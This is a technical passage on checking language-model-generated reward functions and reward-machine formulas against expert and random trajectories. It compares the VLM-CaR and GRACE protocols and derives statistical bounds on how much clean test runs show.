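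| Guarantees if it finds enough witnesses | the existential specification holds, if the model is right | the existential specification holds |
| Costs | writing the model, then 0.36 to 476 seconds per check | building the expert and recording runs, with little computation per check |

Even with a solver, demonstrations are useful for testing the symbolic model itself. For each step of a recorded run, the designer sets s, a and s′ to the recorded values and checks whether R(s, a, s′) is true. This involves no search, so even a run of 500 steps is easy to check. If R is false, the model rules out a transition that happened in the environment, and the designer knows at which step. For example, a model that left out the hiding of doors would fail as soon as a recorded agent stood in a doorway.

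Random runs are useful here because they include actions that an expert rarely tries, such as toggling a wall, while expert runs reach the later parts of the task. In the gripper tasks, the comparison would need to allow small differences in position.

Replaying recordings can reveal only rules that are too strict. If the model allowed the agent to walk through walls, every real run would still conform to it. To find such an error, one can take a trajectory from the solver and run its actions in the environment from the same initial state. If the rules are deterministic, the environment should go through the same states as the trajectory, and the model is wrong at the first step where they differ.

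## Running the test on expert and random trajectories

If nobody has written an environment's rules as constraints, a designer can still run the environment, record what happens, and test the specification on the recorded runs.

1. Run an expert policy and a random policy, and save the mission and the state at every step.
2. Evaluate each formula on every saved state. This gives one row of true and false per formula and run.
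3. Compare the rows with a pass rule. A correct completion formula should turn true in every run that finishes the task, and it should stay false in most runs of a policy that gets nowhere.
4. If a formula breaks the rule, describe the failure to the language model that wrote it, and test the new version on the same runs.
5. Start training once all formulas pass.

Checking eight formulas on a hundred LockedRoom runs of 190 steps each requires about 150,000 evaluations of short expressions, which takes seconds. Most of the effort goes into building the expert and finding runs on which a wrong formula gives different results from a right one.

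### The original test in VLM-CaR

The test comes from VLM-CaR, a system that writes reward code from pictures. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one image of a task's starting state and one of its finished state. GPT-4 named the goal, split the task into subtasks and wrote Python programs for them. Some programs find objects in an image by their color, shape and size, and others decide whether a subtask is complete. In a MiniGrid room with a key and a locked door, for example, the final programs counted the key as collected once it disappeared from the image. They counted the door as open once its outline changed from a rough square to a smaller rectangle.

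Checking many such programs by eye takes too long, so Venuto and colleagues automated the check with 2 runs of an expert agent and 100 random runs. Each subtask had to be marked complete at some point in both expert runs, but in fewer than 10% of the random runs. (They write the limit as "p%" and set p to 0.1, but they also call it a 10% threshold, so p must be a fraction.) A program that never returns true fails on the expert runs, while one that always returns true passes them and fails only on the random runs.

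When a program failed, Venuto and colleagues asked GPT-4 to try again and refine its approach. For programs that find objects, they also reminded it to use edges, shape and color, and after five failures they suggested checking only color or simple shapes. None of these prompts described the run on which the program had failed, whereas Potteiger and colleagues describe the failure in their prompts to GPT-5.

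The VLM-CaR rule requires only that a subtask be complete at some step, which suits the reward its programs computed. The agent received the reward for a subtask the first time the program returned true, and the system then stored the result and did not check that subtask again during the episode. GPT-5's short door formula, which turns false in the doorway, would have passed this test and caused no harm with this kind of reward. A behaviour tree keeps checking finished subtasks, so it needs the extra check for persistence. The version that imitated VLM-CaR by giving each reward only once stayed near zero in the gripper task with two targets.

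Venuto and colleagues also made every key and door in MiniGrid yellow. Their programs had to work for one mission, whereas the LockedRoom formulas have to work for 36.

Most later work checks generated rewards in other ways. Creus Castanyer and colleagues let a person replace their critic model in any round, and had a language model judge 1,000 machines generated for a family of grid worlds. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues also gave the model the experts' propositions, all 120 generated machines were equivalent to the expert-written ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes CARD, a 2025 method that refines reward code with feedback from trajectories, without training a new agent for every draft. A test on recorded runs needs no training and no correct machine for comparison. It also shows the designer the exact step at which a formula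 went wrong, which a judge model may not do.

### The protocol for reward machines

Potteiger and colleagues adapt the test to their five specifications. They collect the expert runs with a policy designed for the deterministic version of the environment. The runs can have any length, and N is 10.

| Specification | Runs | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completion correctness | expert | ψⁱ is true at some step of every run |
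| Object-proximity correctness | expert | φⁱ is true just before ψⁱ turns true, in every run |
| Persistence | expert | no completion formula turns from true to false, in 10 runs |
| Completion non-triviality | random | ψⁱ is false from beginning to end, in 10 runs |
| Object-proximity non-triviality | random | φⁱ is false from beginning to end, in 10 runs |

Expert runs suit the correctness specifications because they complete the task. A policy that never completes it would pass completion correctness vacuously. Expert runs cannot serve as witnesses for non-triviality, because the expert finishes every subtask and goes near every object.

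The pass rule for expert runs is somewhat ambiguous. Potteiger and colleagues write that the three specifications must hold "for all trajectories or N=10 demonstrations". This most naturally means that the two correctness specifications must hold on every run and persistence must hold on at least ten. If the designer records exactly ten expert runs, persistence fails if a formula turns false in any of them. With fifty expert runs, persistence needs to hold on only ten, which is closer to what the specification requires. More runs do not help if the expert always does something unnecessary, such as dropping the key once the door is open.

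The correctness specifications must hold on every trajectory, so the test should include random runs as well as expert ones. In a random run, the agent may open the first door after wandering along the wall, or pick up the key from a side that the expert never uses. If φ¹ is false just before the door opens, the run is a valid counterexample, whether it is expert or random. The random runs are already on disk, so checking them takes almost no extra work.

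The expert runs can also supply a first draft of the action masks. For each leaf of the tree, the designer lists the actions that the expert took while that leaf was running, and the language model then refines the list. The list can easily be too short. If the expert reaches the first door without turning right in any of its ten runs, the navigation mask lacks "right". The list also depends on the formulas, which determine which leaf is running, so a designer should test the formulas before extracting any masks.

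Potteiger and colleagues describe this protocol in an appendix but report no experiment with it. They checked all five of their behaviour trees with Z3 instead, so it is unknown how often the two methods would agree. Ten expert runs would have exposed the short door formula, because every expert has to walk through the doorway, but they could have missed the faulty distance threshold in the gripper task.

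### A share of the runs or a number of runs

VLM-CaR limits the share of random runs in which a formula may be true, while Potteiger and colleagues require a number of random runs in which it is false. One rule can accept a formula that the other rejects.

Venuto and colleagues report a MiniGrid case in which GPT-4 first wrote a program that counted the key as collected when the agent was within a certain distance of it. The agent came that close in 43% of the random runs, which exceeded the 10% limit. After further attempts, GPT-4 wrote the check for whether the key had disappeared.

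Under the rule for reward machines, the result for this program depends on how many random runs the designer records, and the protocol does not fix that number. With 100 runs, about 57 leave the formula false throughout, far more than the ten required, so the formula passes. With exactly ten runs, it passes only if all ten leave it false, which has a probability of 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

Passing with 100 runs is correct under the specification, but non-triviality is a weak requirement that only excludes formulas that are true almost everywhere. The share of random runs in which a program returns true is more informative about training. An untrained agent behaves much like a random policy, so a program that returns true in 43% of random runs would reward the agent in roughly 43% of its early episodes for a key that it usually does not have. This estimate requires random runs as long as a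 training episode, because an agent has more chances to pass the key in 190 steps than in 25.

A persistence check would catch the same fault in LockedRoom. When the agent picks up a key, MiniGrid removes the key from the grid and sets the key's position to −1. The agent then no longer counts as near the key, so a distance-based formula turns false just as the agent completes the subtask, and every completed expert run violates persistence. VLM-CaR had no such check and relied entirely on the random runs.

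### What the VLM-CaR test caught and missed

The random runs also revealed a fault in GPT-4's program for a task where a robot arm sweeps blue blocks into a yellow square. The program treated all the blue blocks as a single shape and miscalculated its center. This center was inside the square more than 10% of the time, so the program failed the test.

Venuto and colleagues also describe a fault that their test would miss, though they did not see it occur. In another task, the arm puts two or three red blocks into green bowls. Suppose a program recognizes only one of the red blocks and reports the task complete once that block is in a bowl. The program returns true in both expert runs, because the expert puts all the blocks into bowls, and false in nearly all the random runs, because a random policy hardly ever gets any block into a bowl. The program therefore passes the test, but an agent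 trained with it can stop after one block.

They suggest an additional rule that the goal should count as reached only within the last x frames of an expert run. If x is shorter than the time needed to place a block, the faulty program goes undetected only when the block it recognizes is the last one placed. With three blocks placed in random order, the probability of this happening in both expert runs is 1/9. With ten expert runs, it falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if the expert always works from left to right and the program always recognizes the rightmost block, the fault goes undetected however many runs there are.

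The number of failed attempts gives some idea of how much work the checks did. For the eight programs that decide whether a subtask or goal is complete, Venuto and colleagues report these counts:

| Task | Program | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | key collected | 2 |
| MiniGrid | door open | 4 |
| MiniGrid | goal reached | 3 |
| Moving a green block to a target | block has moved | 3 |
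| Moving a green block to a target | block at target | 2 |
| Sweeping blue blocks into a square | goal complete | 5 |
| Putting red blocks into bowls | goal complete | 6 |
| Packing a shape into a box | goal complete | 4 |

That makes 29 failures. The twelve programs that find objects failed another 30 times, including 11 for a single "M"-shaped block. None of the completion programs was right at the first attempt, so GPT-4's programs clearly needed some automatic check. It is less clear how many of the failures the recorded runs caught, because the counts include programs that found no object in the first image. The counts also leave out any wrong programs that passed. Indirect evidence suggests that the accepted programs were good enough to train on. Agents trained with the generated rewards solved a MiniGrid task with a key and a door on an 8 × 8 grid, while agents rewarded only at the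 goal did not.

### How far random runs get

Random runs are useful for finding formulas that become true too easily near the start of a task. If ψ¹ is "door_state ≠ locked", it is true at step 0 of every random run, so the problem is easy to see in the data. Random runs are less useful for later subtasks because a random policy rarely reaches them.

Suppose a task has four subtasks, and a random policy completes each one with probability 0.2 once it has completed the earlier ones. It then finishes the whole task in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of its runs. For each subtask, we can compare a correct completion formula with a faulty one that becomes true one subtask early. The faulty formula for subtask 3, for example, is true as soon as subtask 2 is done, and the faulty formula for subtask 1 is true from the start.

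| Subtask | Correct formula is true in | Faulty formula is true in | Verdict with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of runs | 100% of runs | rejects both |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | accepts the correct one, rejects the faulty one |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4% | accepts both |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.8% | accepts both |

The test gives the right answer for both formulas only at subtask 2. At subtask 1 it rejects a correct formula because the subtask is easy. At subtasks 3 and 4 it accepts any formula it is given, and the designer may not notice, since a pass there looks the same as a pass at subtask 2. With 100 random runs, there is a 45% chance that none completes subtask 3. It would take about 6,250 random runs to get ten that finish the task.

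The protocol for reward machines requires at least ten runs in which the formula is false, and adding this requirement changes the result at subtask 1. Out of 100 runs, the correct formula is false in about 80, so it passes, while the faulty formula is never false, so it fails. But the faulty formulas at subtasks 2, 3 and 4 also pass, because they are false in at least 80% of the runs.

Measurements from Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, follow a similar pattern. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) reports how often a random policy reaches each of the game's 22 achievements. The policy collected wood in 24.4% of episodes, placed a table in 4.4% and made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3%. Its rates for a stone pickaxe, iron and diamonds were all 0.0%. A table requires wood, so the policy placed a table in about 18% of the episodes where it collected wood.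 A pickaxe requires a nearby table, so it made a wooden pickaxe in about 7% of the episodes where it placed a table. Assuming a probability of 0.2 per subtask is therefore not especially pessimistic.

Tasks with keys and doors seem to be at least as hard for a random policy. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), a random agent had a success rate of 0.00 in 70-step episodes of MiniGrid's Unlock task, where the agent has to open a locked door. An agent trained on the task succeeded in 93% of episodes and took about 20 steps on average. LockedRoom allows 190 steps, but the agent first has to find and open the right door among several to reach the key.

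The "drop" action further slows a random agent's progress. *On the Complexity of Exploration in Goal-Driven Navigation* (2018) studies grid worlds with keys, locked doors and an exit. It represents each world as a graph of intermediate goals and calculates the exit's hitting time, the expected number of steps until a random walk on the graph first reaches it. Adding an action for dropping the key increased this time significantly because the walk could then undo its own progress. The LockedRoom agent also has this action.

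### When a random policy does well

Potteiger and colleagues assume that the random policy does badly at the task. This assumption is reasonable for LockedRoom as a whole, but it can fail for a single subtask, and in some environments for the entire task.

In Crafter, the random policy woke up safely after sleeping in 93.6% of episodes and collected a sapling in 50.2%. With a 10% limit, a designer would reject correct formulas for waking up, collecting a sapling and collecting wood. The language model would then be asked to repair correct code, and might well make the formula too strict. Recording more random runs does not help, because the share of successful runs stays the same.

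Running more random episodes helps if the rule requires ten runs in which the formula is false. The agent fails to wake up in only about six of 100 random episodes, so the correct formula fails the check. With 300 episodes, the agent fails to wake up in about nineteen, and the formula passes.

Whole tasks vary just as much in how often a random agent completes them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes 43 planning tasks in which the agent has to make part of a colored grid match a target. A random agent reached the target with an average probability of 0.399, always succeeding in nine environments and never in thirteen. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) tests robots on manipulation tasks meant to require memory, and a policy that chose every action at random scored zero.

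Both benchmarks measured the success of a random policy, and a designer can easily do the same before using its runs as negative data. The goal formula g is not under test, so the success rate is the share of random runs in which g is true at the end. Individual subtasks have no such trusted formula, so if ψ¹ is true in 20% of the random runs, either ψ¹ is too loose or the subtask is easy. The designer can usually tell which by replaying a few of these runs and looking at the step where ψ¹ became true.

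### Runs that come closer to success

Random trajectories can miss faults in a specification even when the random policy reliably fails. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* notes that a random policy's failure does not prove that a task requires memory, because a policy that handles objects well but remembers nothing might still succeed. Similarly, a formula that stays false while an agent wanders around may become true for an agent that does nearly everything right but stops before finishing the task. A partly trained agent is likely to behave this way, so such faults matter in training.

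Venuto and colleagues had policies suitable for this test but used them for another purpose. For their three robot-arm tasks, they ran an expert, a suboptimal policy that took 30% of its actions at random, a novice that took 50% at random, and a fully random policy. They compared the rewards that the finished programs gave each policy. In the task with the blue blocks, the rewards clearly separated all four policies. In the other two tasks, the suboptimal policy scored close to the expert. The rewards alone cannot show whether it was almost as good or the programs failed to detect its mistakes.

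The novice's runs, used as negative data, could have closed the gap with the red blocks. Some of them would probably end with one block in a bowl and another on the table. A program that recognizes only the delivered block would report success in such a run, while the simulator's own success signal would report failure, and the designer could find the fault from the disagreement. This requires that signal or another reliable label for each run, because a policy with 30% random actions often completes the task and its runs can't all be counted as failures. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach and includes runs by the agent being trained among its negative examples.

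*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) mixes expert and random control within a single run. Its recordings are used to train a model that predicts rewards from camera images of 24 robot tasks, not to test formulas, but the same problem arises. Expert runs resemble one another, and random runs cover only a small part of the state space. The expert therefore controls the robot until it has solved the task. A random policy then takes over until it has undone the solution, and the expert returns to solve the task again.

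Krack and colleagues also changed the random policy. A robot that picks a new random action at every step stays roughly where it was because its movements largely cancel out, so they repeat each action n times, with n depending on the task. This would also help a LockedRoom agent. Choosing randomly from seven actions, it moves forward only about 27 times in 190 steps and turns about twice as often. Repeating "forward" takes it across a room. But repeating "toggle" an even number of times opens a door and closes it again, so a designer might want to exempt that action.

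To test formulas for late subtasks, a designer can hand control to the random policy earlier than Krack and colleagues do. For subtask i, the expert completes subtasks 1 to i−1, and the random policy takes over from there. In the example with four subtasks, the random policy then completes subtask i in 20% of the runs, whatever its place in the sequence. A correct formula is true in those runs only, while a formula that turns true one subtask early is true in all runs, because the expert has already met its condition. With 100 runs per subtask, or 400 in total, the designer can tell the two apart at every stage. The limit has to be between 20% and 100%, since a limit of 10% would reject every correct formula.

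Handing control back and forth also tests whether a completion formula turns false when the agent undoes the subtask, which none of the five specifications requires. For the task with the green block, GPT-4 wrote a program that counts the first subtask as done once the block has moved from its initial position. Suppose a designer used this program to decide whether a gripper is holding a block. It would turn true when the gripper lifts the block and stay true after the gripper drops it somewhere else, so the agent would receive no penalty and the tree would not return to the first subtask. An expert that never drops the block cannot reveal this error. If a random policy takes over while the gripper is holding the block, it will eventually open the gripper, and the designer can check whether the formula turns false at that step.

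Runs from the random policy are unsuitable for checking persistence, because that policy is designed to undo subtasks. If a designer requires persistence on every recorded run and includes these, a correct formula will fail the check.

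## How much a passed test shows

Runs without violations cannot prove that a specification always holds, but under certain conditions the designer can use them to calculate an upper limit on how often violations occur. This limit applies to the policy that produced the recordings, but the designer wants to know about the agent that will train with the reward machine.

### A bound from clean runs

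Let q be the expert's violation rate, the probability that one of its runs violates the specification. If n runs are independent, the probability that all of them conform is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular adverse event, and stresses that much uncertainty remains when n is small.

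| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

From about 30 runs on, 3/n is a good approximation.

VLM-CaR used two expert runs. A formula that fails in half of the expert's runs has a 25% chance of passing a test on two runs. With the ten runs that Potteiger and colleagues propose, that chance falls to 0.1%, but a formula that fails in 10% of the expert's runs still has a 35% chance of passing.

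Engineers use the same bound for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. The safety standard IEC 61508 sets five conditions for such a claim. The tests must have the same distribution as real use, they must be independent, the testers must be able to detect every failure, there must be more than 100 tests, and none may fail. A reward machine that passes on ten expert runs meets the last condition but possibly none of the others.

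### Why ten runs can count as fewer

A deterministic expert always takes the same action in the same situation, so if the environment is also deterministic, the expert's runs differ only when the starting layout or the mission differs. Ten runs with one layout and one mission are ten copies of a single run, so the bound is 95% instead of 26%. With five different starts, each recorded twice, n is 5 and the bound is 45%.

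Even ten different starts cover at most 10 of LockedRoom's 36 task variants. Suppose ψ¹ is wrong in exactly one variant, and each run has a random mission. Ten runs have a 75% chance of missing that variant, and the designer needs 107 runs for a 95% chance of including it. Recording one run per variant guarantees that it is included in only 36 runs. A machine that fails every time in one variant can also have an overall violation rate below 5%, because that variant comes up in only 2.8% of episodes.

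Long runs do not make up for having few runs. Ten LockedRoom runs can contain 1,900 steps, but the steps within a run depend on one another, and an expert run typically has only one step per subtask where object-proximity correctness can be checked.

A pass is also weaker evidence if the formula was repaired after failing earlier. Bishop and Povyakalo note that after a failure, engineers have to correct the protection software and test it again from scratch. In the demonstration test, the designer reuses the same runs, and the language model may fit the new formula to them. Even if the model learns nothing about the runs, each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose it writes seven formulas, and each fails in half of the expert's runs. If their failures are unrelated, the probability that at least one formula passes on two runs is 87%. To get a valid bound for the final formula,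 the designer has to test it on new runs.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists other reasons why unreliable software might pass every test. The inputs may all have been easy, or the procedure that generates them may never reach the region where the software fails. An assessor needs other evidence to rule these explanations out. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubts about whether tests are independent in the calculation, which gives more cautious bounds.

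How much a passed test shows depends on the choice of runs. Suppose 95% of a language model's formulas are right. If each wrong formula fails in 10% of expert runs, passing ten runs lowers the probability that a formula is wrong from 5% to 1.8%. But if the wrong formulas never fail in expert runs, because the expert avoids the situations where they are wrong, the probability stays at 5% however many runs a formula passes.

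### From the expert to the learner

The agent in training, or learner, acts differently from the expert and so produces different trajectories. Let P_E(τ) and P_L(τ) be the probabilities of trajectory τ under the expert and the learner, and let V be the set of trajectories that violate the specification. The two violation rates, q_E and q_L, are the total probabilities of V under the two policies. If C is the largest value of P_L(τ)/P_E(τ), then

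q_L = Σ P_L(τ) = Σ [P_L(τ)/P_E(τ)] · P_E(τ) ≤ C · Σ P_E(τ) = C · q_E

where each sum runs over the trajectories in V. The learner's violation rate is therefore at most C times the expert's. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half, while the learner always passes on the left and otherwise does the same. Then C is 2, and ten clean expert runs limit the learner's violation rate to 52%.

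Both policies act in the same environment, so the starting-state and transition probabilities cancel, and P_L(τ)/P_E(τ) equals the product of π_L(a|s)/π_E(a|s) over all steps. If the learner takes an action that the expert never takes in the same state, a denominator is zero and C is infinite. The bound then gives no information, however many clean runs the expert has produced. If the expert is deterministic, a single different action is enough to make C infinite.

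Random runs avoid the zero, but this doesn't help much. A policy that chooses uniformly among seven actions gives each a probability of 1/7, so over 50 steps C can be as large as 7⁵⁰, or about 10⁴².

For a deterministic expert, a more useful bound treats the runs that stay on the expert's path separately. On that path, the expert takes each action with probability 1, so no trajectory is more likely under the learner than under the expert. These runs contribute at most q_E to the learner's violation rate. In the worst case, all other runs are violations, so

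q_L ≤ q_E + probability that the learner leaves the expert's path

Suppose the learner has a 5% chance of departing from the expert's action at each step. The probability that it matches the expert for 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even if the expert never violates the specification, the learner could violate it in up to 92% of its runs. To lower that limit to 5%, the learner would have to depart from the expert's action at only about one step in 1,000.

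This worst case is often too pessimistic, because many departures from the expert's path do not affect the formulas. An agent that turns around with two left turns instead of the expert's two right turns ends up in the same cell, facing the same way. A designer can therefore group runs by the features that affect the formulas, such as whether the agent drops the key before it opens the locked door, and compare how often each group occurs under the two policies.

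Bishop and Povyakalo do this for different kinds of reactor emergency. If the mix of emergencies in operation differs from the mix in the tests, they multiply the bound by the largest ratio between a group's share in operation and its share in the tests. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five groups, which gives a 95% bound of 0.1%. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the smallest group. If this group makes up 10.2% of emergencies in operation, the ratio is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%, though an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests in this group lowers the bound to about 0.2%.

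For reward machines, extra runs are most useful in groups that are rare for the expert and common for the learner. If a group has no expert runs, all the learner's runs in it must count as possible violations. The method also assumes that a run in a given group is as likely to fail under the learner's policy as under the expert's, so a group such as "opens the door" may be too broad if the learner approaches the door from a different side than the expert.

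Offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, has similar ratios, called coverage or concentrability coefficients. They usually compare how often two policies take a given action in a given state, instead of comparing whole trajectories. Suppose the expert approaches both the door and the key from the left in some runs, and both from the right in the others. A learner that approaches the door from the left and the key from the right follows a trajectory that the expert never produces, although every step may occur in some expert run. Covering the steps is enough for object-proximity correctness, which compares neighboring states, but not for completion correctness, which depends on the whole run. Both kinds of ratio are infinite if the learner takes an action in a state where the expert never takes it.

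### How small departures add up

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a policy learns to predict the expert's action from recorded states. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learned policy influences which states it encounters later. These states can therefore differ from those in its training data, which is a case of covariate shift.

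If the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε, rather than about Tε. This is because a single mistake can lead to a state that appears in no demonstration, and the policy may then go wrong at every remaining step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the model is wrong 5% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, it makes about 20 mistakes in 50 steps when it has to continue from its own outputs, compared with 2.5 if mistakes did not accumulate.

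For a specification, the effect is smaller by a factor of T, because a run with many violations counts only once. The probability of leaving the expert's path is at most Tε, so q_L is at most q_E + Tε.

Later work is more favorable to imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to T instead of T². The result requires a deterministic expert, a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert, measured on a fixed scale, did not grow as the runs got longer.

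This result does not apply to an agent that trains with a reward machine, because the agent never sees the expert's actions and does not imitate them. It starts out close to random and may settle on a different strategy that earns just as much reward. A departure rate of 5% per step is therefore optimistic for most of training.

Training also makes the trajectories that the machine rewards more common, even when the reward is a mistake. For example, the program that recognizes only one of the red blocks is almost never wrong on expert or random runs. But if training with it goes well, nearly all of the agent's runs may end with that block delivered and the task unfinished.

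### Held-out accuracy in GRACE

Sapora and colleagues tested their generated rewards on new recordings and also measured how well agents learned from those rewards. In their system, GRACE, a language model reads recordings of an expert and of a random policy and writes a reward function in Python. A search program scores the function by how well it separates the expert's states from the random policy's. The program then gives the model some of the states the function got wrong, prompts the model for a revision and keeps the best versions for the next round.

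One set of experiments used 20 levels of BabyAI, a family of grid worlds with instructions in English. The expert was a bot that solves the levels optimally, and the negative examples came from an untrained agent. For each level, Sapora and colleagues recorded about 500 runs of each kind. GRACE generated its code from at most eight runs of each kind, and the rest formed the test set. BabyAI episodes end on success, so only the last state of an expert run counts as an expert state. A score of 1.00 means the code gives all the expert states higher values than the negative ones.

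The table gives the accuracy on the test set, averaged over the 20 levels.

| Negative runs | 1 expert run | 2 expert runs | 4 expert runs | 8 expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Accuracy rises from 0.61 with one expert and one negative run to 1.00 with eight of each. Most of the gain comes from the expert runs. With a single expert run, going from one negative run to eight makes no clear difference. GRACE had already selected the code that did best on the runs used to write it, so the low scores on the left show that, after repeated repairs, passing on one or two runs is weak evidence that the code is correct.

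If code makes no errors on the test set of about 490 new expert runs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.6%. But those runs come from the same bot, so the bound doesn't apply to runs from a newly trained agent.

### When agents trained on the generated rewards

Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the generated rewards and, for comparison, on the true reward, which the agent receives only for success. On 16 of the 20 levels, the agent with GRACE's reward did at least as well. These are some of the success rates:

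| Level | True reward | GRACE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDoorLoc | 39% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 74% | 99% |
| OpenTwoDoors | 100% | 100% |
| Open | 30% | 22% |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 79% | 35% |

OpenMatchingDoor has by far the largest shortfall. The level has one room with a key and several doors of different colors, and the agent has to open the door that matches the key. GRACE's code reached an accuracy of 1.00 on this level, as on the others, but the agent succeeded less than half as often with this code as with the true reward.

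Sapora and colleagues do not explain this result. When a reward does well on recordings but trains agents badly, they assume it is poorly shaped, meaning it gives the agent too little guidance on the way to the goal. They then ask the language model to rewrite the reward so that it rises steadily over the course of an expert run. On OpenTwoDoors, where agents had been getting stuck, this greatly improved learning speed and the final success rate. Shaping could also explain why GRACE's reward beat the true one on OpenDoorLoc and GoToDoor. A reward that recognizes partial progress can be easier to learn from than the true reward, even though it cannot be more correct.

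On OpenMatchingDoor, the recordings might also have lacked an important case. For example, if the untrained agent rarely opens a door, code that rewards opening *any* door could pass the test. Checking the trained agent's failed episodes could show whether this happened. If GRACE's code gives a high reward for opening the wrong door, the code is wrong. If it gives a low reward in those episodes, the problem is in the shaping or the training.

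Two other levels provide better evidence of missing cases. In OpenTwoDoors, the agent has to open two doors in a given order, and GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order. In SortColors, it has to move a red ball and a blue ball into each other's rooms, and some rewards required only that it pick up both balls and drop them anywhere. The bot always follows the instructions, so its runs alone cannot expose either fault. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative example would easily fix such errors. For OpenTwoDoors, this could be a run in which the agent opens both doors in the wrong order. An untrained agent is unlikely to do this, but an agent that earns the same reward for either order could easily do it by opening the nearer door first.

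### Adding the learner's own runs

GRACE can therefore collect negative examples from the learner. It trains an agent for a limited time on the best reward so far, adds the agent's runs to the negative examples, and has the language model revise the reward. Ross and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy for imitation learning, called DAgger. It runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state that the policy visits, and retrains on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the total loss from those mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

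Sapora and colleagues used the learner's runs only for four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They added new runs ten times and revised the reward only if it did badly on them. The resulting agents reached 77% to 97% of the return that agents achieved with the true reward. These results do not show how much the added runs contributed. For BabyAI, they considered added runs unnecessary because GRACE could already recover the optimal reward from the initial runs. High accuracy on held-out runs only weakly supports this, since those runs come from the same two policies as the initial ones.

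Counting all the learner's runs as negative also becomes a problem as the learner improves, because a correct reward then loses points for recognizing the learner's successes. The designer of a reward machine can avoid this by using the goal formula g to separate successful runs from failed ones. Testing object-proximity correctness does not require g, because the property must hold on every run.

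These checks add almost no computation during training, because the labelling function already evaluates the formulas at every step. The designer only has to save the results and compare them with the specifications. Potteiger and colleagues update the policy every 2,048 steps, which is enough for ten full-length LockedRoom episodes. If the designer pauses the updates for six such batches, the agent can complete more than 59 episodes. If these episodes are independent and none contains a violation, the current policy's violation rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only until the next update changes the policy, but a violation at any point in training is a valid counterexample that the designer can send to the language model.

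## When every expert trajectory violates a valid specification

Persistence is an existential specification, so it can hold even if many runs undo a finished subtask. But the demonstration test rejects a formula when too few of the expert's runs satisfy it. Potteiger and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in LockedRoom. If the expert always drops the key after opening a door, all its runs violate persistence, although an agent could just as well hold the key until it reaches the goal.

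### An expert that drops the key

Potteiger and colleagues spell out the formulas only for the first subtask. Natural versions of the other three completion formulas are

ψ²: key_position = −1

ψ³: locked_door_state = open ∨ locked_door_state = −1

ψ⁴: agent_position = goal_position

The key's position is −1 while the agent carries it. In the table below, run A is the expert's, and in run B the agent keeps the key. The two runs are the same until the locked door opens.

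| Run | Event | ψ¹ | ψ² | ψ³ | ψ⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | start | false | false | false | false |
| A and B | first door opens | true | false | false | false |
| A and B | agent picks up the key | true | true | false | false |
| A and B | locked door opens | true | true | true | false |
| A | agent drops the key beside the door | true | **false** | true | false |
| A | agent reaches the goal | true | false | true | true |
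| B | agent enters the last room with the key | true | true | true | false |
| B | agent reaches the goal | true | true | true | true |

Run A violates only persistence, at the one point where ψ² turns from true to false. In run B, no formula ever turns false, so run B is a witness. Run A meets both correctness specifications because every formula turns true at some step and the agent is next to the right object each time.

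Agents do behave like this. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), a test of multimodal models in interactive environments, includes a task in which the model must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. In one run, after opening the door, the model turned aside, dropped the key on an empty cell, turned back and went on to the box. Its stated reason was that the key was no longer needed.

### Why more runs do not help

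Let r be the probability that the expert keeps the key to the end of a run. A sample of n runs then contains nr witnesses on average, and the test requires ten. If r is 2%, ten runs have an 82% chance of containing no witnesses, while about 500 runs would contain ten on average. A larger sample reduces this sampling noise.

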